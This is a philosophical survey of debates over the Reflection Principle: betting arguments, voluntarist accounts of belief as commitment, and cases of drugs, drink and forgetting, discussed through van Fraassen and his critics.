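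Briggs answers by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt, drawing on a comparison with ordinary belief. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs cannot both be true. Someone who believes that she *has* contradictory beliefs about the rain must be wrong about something, but her belief about herself could be true. She doubts herself, perhaps with good reason. Likewise, a person who violates Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalize, and this suspicion is coherent even if the failure would not be.

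The same distinction applies to bets made at a single time. A person who suspects that her present credences break the laws of probability can lose money to a bookie through such bets, even if her credences obey those laws. So Briggs, unlike Christensen, doesn't attribute the weakness of the argument for Reflection to the passage of time, and can keep the betting argument for conditionalization.

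One awkward consequence is that the diner counts as incoherent over time, because he fails to conditionalize when he forgets what he ate. Briggs accepts that such incoherence is sometimes unavoidable, and that people who foresee it ought to doubt themselves. But if forgetting a meal is enough to make him incoherent, incoherence over time is not always a failure of rationality.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, argues that a person is incoherent only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, much as a contradiction is false whatever its terms mean. The bets against someone who violates Reflection do not meet this standard, because the bookie's profit depends on what "her later credence is r" means. Rescorla objects that people bet on what a sentence actually means, so what it might have meant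 is irrelevant.

Rescorla's own objection is that the betting argument assumes infallible knowledge of credences. It also applies to the bookie, who has to know the bettor's later credence. In the horse race, suppose the bettor's odds in the morning are 2 to 1, but the bookie misreads them and never offers to buy back Bet 1. She has paid 3/4 plus 1/30 for all three bets. If the horse loses, she collects 1 on Bet 1 and 1/12 on Bet 3, and comes out 0.30 ahead.

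One response is to restrict Reflection to people who will know their own later credences. Rescorla, following Mahtani, points out that this doesn't make the principle any more plausible. The woman on LSQ, for example, may know that her credence is 0.99. Rescorla's proof that some people can violate Reflection without facing a sure loss is not much help with her case either, since it covers only people who conditionalize, and he leaves memory loss aside. In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) defends principles that Rescorla rejects, by appealing to the practical requirements that coherence and updating policies have to meet. He grants that Rescorla's results have some value where formal epistemology borders on theories of cognition.

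### Deferring to the better-informed self

If trust in a future opinion depends on how good the opinion will be, it may not matter that the opinion is one's own or that it lies in the future. Hedden defends the first point in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that a person's relation to her past and future selves is no different, in any way that matters for rationality, from her relation to other people. He therefore rejects both Reflection and conditionalization.

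Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the second step but still treats the subject as a person's relation to her own opinions. Spohn's full principle tells a person to defer to whichever of her two states of opinion she takes to be superior. If she expects to learn something, she should defer to her later opinions, as in the original principle. If she expects to forget something or to take a drug, she should keep her present opinion, even supposing that she will lose it. If she has already forgotten something, she should defer to what she used to think. Van Fraassen's 1995 answer to the counterexamples was that the epistemic self does not survive such episodes, which Spohn calls a strange reply.

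This backward-looking rule helps explain why the diner is blameless. Spohn derives from it that a person who is sure she has forgotten something should have a credence equal to the average of the credences she might have had before, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A year after the dinner, the man thinks there is a 0.1 probability that he was certain at the time that he was eating spaghetti, and 0.9 that he was certain he wasn't. The weighted average is 0.1, which is the credence he has. The woman on LSQ is harder to excuse, because if she remembers that yesterday she thought she couldn't fly, and admits that she was thinking more clearly then, she should now think she can't fly.

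But she may not admit it, and Spohn lets each person judge which of her states is superior. He mentions people who claim to have had epiphanies. If the woman takes the drug to be a revelation, his principle lets her keep her 0.99. A critic would have to argue separately that she is wrong about the drug.

The principle also has trouble with changes that are partly good and partly bad. Applied just once to the Persi case, it implies that the woman's credence in heads, supposing that she will become certain of it, should be 1 if her later state is superior and 0.5 if it is inferior. The right answer is 0.95. Spohn's remedy is to split such changes in two. The woman first learns what Persi says, which takes her credence to 0.95, and then trusts him too much, which takes it to 1. She should defer to her state after the first step.

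Splitting the change doesn't work so well when the bad part comes first. A doctor might suppose tonight that she will forget a detail of a patient's history, then receive a test result, and end up 40 percent confident that the patient is ill. On that supposition, she shouldn't simply adopt the 0.4, because it ignores the detail, but she shouldn't dismiss it either, because it reflects the test. She has to work out what she would have thought if she had received the result without forgetting anything, and Spohn leaves open how a general principle could tell her to do this. Distorted Reflection applies to her, but she has to make the same calculation to find D_r.

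## Whether belief as commitment explains Reflection

In *Belief and the Will*, van Fraassen compared credences to promises to explain why he thought it matters a great deal whether a later opinion is one's own. It would hardly matter if a later opinion deserved trust only as far as it was likely to be good. If someone promises a friend a horse and adds that she doubts she will deliver it, she undercuts her promise as well as making a prediction about herself. Van Fraassen's voluntarist view treats avowals as commitments, so on that view a person who distrusts the credences she may come to have undercuts her own opinions in the same way.

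Green and Hitchcock ask why van Fraassen needs the comparison with promises, since a sound betting argument would already establish Reflection. If that argument fails, the comparison has to support the principle alone. They answer that even if the betting argument is sound, a theory of belief should yield Reflection independently of it. The betting argument might show that people who violate the principle are making a mistake without showing what about belief makes it one. So they test voluntarism by trying to derive Reflection from what commitments are, without appealing to bets.

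### From promises to credences

The derivation begins with conditional promises. A breeder who promises her neighbor a horse if her mare foals owes him one in that case and nothing otherwise. The condition can also be another promise. She might say today that if she promises him a horse tomorrow, he will get one. Tomorrow's promise would bind her anyway, but if she refused to say this today, he would have reason to doubt anything she promised him tomorrow. Green and Hitchcock call the rule behind this the Sincerity Principle. In substance, a person who supposes that she will make a promise must already be committed to keeping it.

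To extend the Sincerity Principle to credences, we have to say what a credence commits a person to. The natural answer is a fair price for a bet. If her credence that a horse will win is 1/3, she is committed to finding 33 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins. The counterpart of the Sincerity Principle is then that if she supposes her credence will be 1/3 tomorrow, she must now be committed to finding 33 cents fair tomorrow.

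Reflection instead governs the price that a bettor finds fair *today* for a bet that goes ahead only if her credence tomorrow is 1/3. The bettor in van Fraassen's horse race can violate it while keeping every commitment she made. She can sincerely undertake to trade at 33 cents in the morning if her odds are then 2 to 1, and in the morning she does so. But tonight she would sell the same ticket for 25 cents, with the sale void unless her odds turn out to be 2 to 1.

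Keeping a promise brings about the thing promised. If the breeder is going to keep tomorrow's promise, her neighbor will get a horse, so she should already expect him to get one. Keeping to tomorrow's credence only means trading at a certain price, which doesn't affect which horse wins, so expecting to do it doesn't give her the same kind of reason to adopt that credence now.

Green and Hitchcock try to close the gap by considering the bettor's two commitments together. She is willing to sell a ticket tonight for 25 cents and buy it back in the morning for 33. The only thing wrong with this combination is that she is sure to lose 8 cents if both trades go through. So the claim that nobody could sincerely undertake both commitments relies on the betting argument, which the derivation was meant to do without.

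Their second attempt leaves out prices and treats a credence as a commitment to the proposition itself, which can be stronger or weaker. Being certain of A is then a commitment of full strength, like a promise. If a person supposes that she will be fully committed to A tomorrow, she must be fully committed to it now:

P_t(A | p_{t+x}(A) = 1) = 1

This is Reflection for a later credence of 1. But at that value Reflection coincides with Confidence, the demand to be certain that one's later credence will match the objective chance, so the case of certainty generalizes equally well to either principle.

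If anything, the comparison with promises favors Confidence. People keep promises by making the facts match what they said. If the facts can match a credence of 7/12 at all, they presumably do so when the chance is 7/12, so a sincere person with that credence would have to expect the chance to be 7/12. The woman who knows that her coin's chance of heads is either 1/2 or 2/3 is sure that it is not 7/12. By this standard, her having a credence of 7/12 would be like promising a horse she knows she can't supply, even though it is the credence she ought to have.

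Green and Hitchcock concede that a fuller version of voluntarism might succeed where these sketches fail. They also think an avowal can both describe and commit. An engineer who tells a client she is nearly sure a bridge will hold reports her state of mind and also vouches for the bridge. The client could complain if the engineer was lying about how sure she felt, or if she felt sure but had never done the calculations. So a descriptivist can agree that avowals carry commitments, as long as they are also reports.

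### The weather forecaster

In his 1995 paper on Ulysses and the Sirens, van Fraassen defends Reflection without relying on bets, which is what Green and Hitchcock had asked for, though he does not cite them. He had come to think that betting arguments rest on a model of decision that may be too simple and are useful mainly as illustrations.

Van Fraassen's new argument concerns a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain on the 6 p.m. news and updates it overnight for the 8 a.m. news. Suppose the forecaster announces 50 percent in the evening, but under his own procedures any data that could come in overnight will bring the figure below 20 percent. The evening forecast is defective because listeners who can't wait until morning use it as the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and his own procedures imply that it is too high.

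The forecaster's father, who either believes something or doesn't, has a similar problem. Suppose he thinks tonight that it will either rain or snow, but his rules for changing his mind will make him rule out snow by morning whatever he observes. If snow is coming, he is bound to replace tonight's true belief with a false one.

Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have at a given later time, a principle he calls General Reflection. It looks much less demanding than the original principle, since expecting to be overconfident or underconfident only widens the range.

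But General Reflection also covers the values that a person expects quantities to have, and this allows him to recover the original principle. In the horse race, consider a quantity that is 0 if the bettor's odds tomorrow are not 2 to 1. If they are 2 to 1, the quantity is 2/3 if the horse wins and −1/3 if it loses. In the morning she will expect it to be 0 on average whatever her odds are. If they are 2 to 1, her credence in a win is 1/3, and

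1/3 × 2/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 0

Since 0 is the only value she could arrive at, General Reflection requires her to expect 0 tonight as well. In fact, with a credence of 0.1 in those odds and a win, and 0.3 in those odds and a loss, she expects

0.1 × 2/3 − 0.3 × 1/3 = −1/30

which is the amount that the bookie would have won from her. The answer is 0 only if her credence in a win, given odds of 2 to 1, is 1/3, as the original principle requires. General Reflection is therefore stricter than it looks, at least for people who have precise credences and will know what they are.

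This argument supplies the step missing from the derivation from promises. Green and Hitchcock could derive what the bettor must find fair tomorrow, but they could not explain why that should affect her credences tonight. If she resembles the forecaster, it should affect them because she already knows what her valuation will be tomorrow and has no good reason to hold a different one tonight.

She does have a good reason, though, if she expects her judgment to be worse in the morning. Listeners prefer the 8 a.m. forecast because it uses more data. If they knew that the forecaster would spend the night drinking and misread his charts, both they and he would do better to rely on the evening forecast.

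### Taking responsibility for later opinions

Van Fraassen therefore has to explain why a person should endorse future changes in her opinions in advance, and he returns to commitment to do so. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that belief in materialism is caused by a dietary deficiency. She is not a materialist, but she learns that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The evidence suggests that she will become a materialist. He thinks she should say that, now that she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than announce the change as she might announce that her hair will turn gray.

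This draws on the philosopher Stuart Hampshire's idea that people sometimes know what they will do because they intend to do it, without inferring it from evidence about themselves. Van Fraassen illustrates the idea with a woman who answers a man's marriage proposal by saying that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78 percent of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing outside the person's control gets in the way. He may believe her and still feel that she has not given him the answer he wanted.

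The deficiency might also destroy the scientist's ability to tell a considered opinion from an impulse. In that case, van Fraassen says, in five years she will have no genuine opinion about materialism. He compares this to death, since Reflection makes no demands about a time when a person will have no opinions. He thinks the same applies when she will only be talking in her sleep or repeating what a torturer dictates. So anyone who foresees a lapse in her judgment must commit herself to avoiding it if she can, and if she can't, there will be no later opinion for Reflection to apply to.

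To explain what is wrong with refusing the commitment, van Fraassen turns to a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It will rain, and I don't believe that it will" may be true of someone, and her neighbor can coherently believe that it is, but she cannot coherently believe it of herself. The equivalent for credences would be to have 80 percent confidence in the conjunction "it will rain and my credence in rain is 30 percent." Reflection, applied to the present moment, limits confidence in that conjunction to 30 percent.

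The parallel with Moore's paradox is much weaker for later credences. "I am eating spaghetti, and in a year I won't believe that I was" is not paradoxical. Van Fraassen acknowledges that Moore's paradox concerns only present opinion, so he has to rely on commitment to extend it to future opinion.

Hinchman (2012), in *Reflection, Disagreement, and Context*, doubts that treating belief as commitment can explain Reflection. Ulysses concludes that he ought to sail past the Sirens, but he can't just intend to, because he expects to give up the plan when he hears them, so he needs to be tied to the mast. An intention has to last until it is time to act, but a belief doesn't have to last until any later action, so it can be a perfectly good belief even if the person who holds it expects to abandon it.

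Hinchman gives the example of a woman who thinks the suburbs are for sellouts and expects to think otherwise after having children. She will weigh the same evidence differently, without having learned anything new about the suburbs. If she takes responsibility for this later outlook and treats it as a continuation of her own, it bears on what she should think now. But she doesn't have to take this attitude towards every outlook she expects to have.

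Her case is awkward for van Fraassen because as a parent she will be sane and sincere, and so will have genuine opinions. He could reply that if she thinks the change would be a mistake, she should resolve to resist it, and if she doesn't, she should be less sure about the suburbs now. This is a fair challenge to her certainty. But it supports Reflection only if she thinks that parents weigh the evidence at least as well as she does, and a commitment to reason carefully doesn't give her a reason to think so.

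A related worry is whether it should matter that an opinion is one's own. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, imagines meeting a fish expert at a party while carrying a device that finds a point about fish on which they disagree and replaces his belief with hers. He should use it, since she knows more than he does. If she knew less, he shouldn't, and if they were equally reliable, it would make no difference. His old belief gets no extra weight for being his. Christensen is arguing against the idea that people have a special reason to keep their present beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to their future beliefs.

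Van Fraassen could answer that it matters whose opinion it is, because the scientist can take care over how she changes her own mind but not over how a stranger changes his. This is true, but then her commitment supports trust by making her later opinion better. Rational Joe, who corrects the biases he knows about, trusts his later credences for the same reason, and we don't need voluntarism to explain why.

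### Drugs, drink and forgetting

The dilemma is supposed to deal with LSQ, the drug that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly. If a woman who expects to take it can resist its effect, she should resolve to do so, and then she won't become 99 percent confident. If she can't resist it, her confidence won't be a genuine opinion. That second claim is plausible if the drug leaves her raving. But the drug might change only this one belief, so that she still checks the wind before trying to fly and explains her plans to her friends. It is hard to see why her confidence wouldn't then be a genuine opinion, except that she disowns it now, before taking the drug.

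Van Fraassen does let her present view decide the matter, because he restricts Reflection to later opinions that she now classifies as genuinely hers. This protects the principle, but if she can decline to count a later credence as an opinion whenever she distrusts it enough, Reflection no longer guides her on which credences to trust.

Van Fraassen admits that there is a slippery slope between madness and sober forecasting. His example of a case in between is a diner who has had an aperitif, a bottle or two of wine and a brandy, and who speaks confidently of driving home. In a similar example of Maher's, a man is sure that ten drinks will make him overconfident, and he regards the overconfidence as his own. Van Fraassen replies that this is unrealistic, partly because nobody is sure what drink will do to him. But Reflection concerns what the man thinks *on the supposition* that he will be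 confident. He may not know whether the drinks will make him confident or gloomy, and still think that if he ends up confident, he will be too confident.

Forgetting is harder for van Fraassen to explain away. He discusses Talbott's example with a breakfast croissant in place of the spaghetti. He suggests that a year later he should have a definite opinion about how often he used to eat croissants, but none about whether he ate one on any particular day. His credence about any such day would then be completely vague, covering the whole range from 0 to 1. Since his present credence lies in that range, he satisfies General Reflection.

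But people go from rates to particular cases all the time, as the man who eats spaghetti one night in ten does when he arrives at 0.1. Van Fraassen also concedes, in a note on a related example, that vagueness doesn't help someone who is now certain and thinks he may later have a definite opinion that falls short of certainty. The man eating spaghetti is in this position.

The dilemma also doesn't help with the man who will forget his dinner. His later credence will be a genuine opinion. He could resolve to remember the dinner, but van Fraassen himself suggests that a rational person might have a policy of discarding memories that are unlikely to be useful. Van Fraassen asks what the point of forming the later opinion would be if it has no bearing on what the man thinks now. The later opinion will be useful next year, when the man no longer has tonight's better information.

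Van Fraassen also allows that people can knowingly violate Reflection. Someone may expect to be able to manage her opinions rationally and also expect that she won't bother, as people who can afford to pay their taxes sometimes cheat. He considers this human and, other things being equal, permissible, but he still calls her opinions incoherent. The comparison with taxes suggests that they aren't. A person who cheats next April does something wrong in April, but her prediction tonight that she will cheat is accurate.

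So van Fraassen's 1995 argument closes Green and Hitchcock's gap only for someone who already has grounds to endorse the way her opinions will change. A commitment to changing them well is not enough, because she may have good evidence that she will fail to do so or that, like the man in the spaghetti example, she will lose information through no fault of her own.

### Reflection as a rule about avowals

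Beardman (2013), in *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle*, keeps the link with avowals but gives up the claim about authority. Beardman agrees with the critics that people with ordinary failings need not treat their later opinions as authoritative, but thinks this criticism misses the point of Reflection. On this reading, the principle is about what avowals mean, not about reasons for belief, and it limits how a person can endorse her future self as a believer.

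This account fits the example of the promised horse better than either of Green and Hitchcock's derivations does. Someone who endorses her later judgment and then refuses to follow it seems to take back what she has just said, however reliable she is. The drug and memory cases also threaten Reflection less. The woman who expects to take LSQ, for example, predicts that she will be confident that she can fly, but she doesn't endorse that confidence.

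The difficulty is that van Fraassen's equation contains a prediction of just this kind. In 1995 he explains that the outer P expresses the speaker's attitude, while the later credence inside the brackets is a fact about her. If she must also endorse that credence, the rule no longer applies when she merely supposes that she will have it, and she has to decide in some other way how far to trust it.
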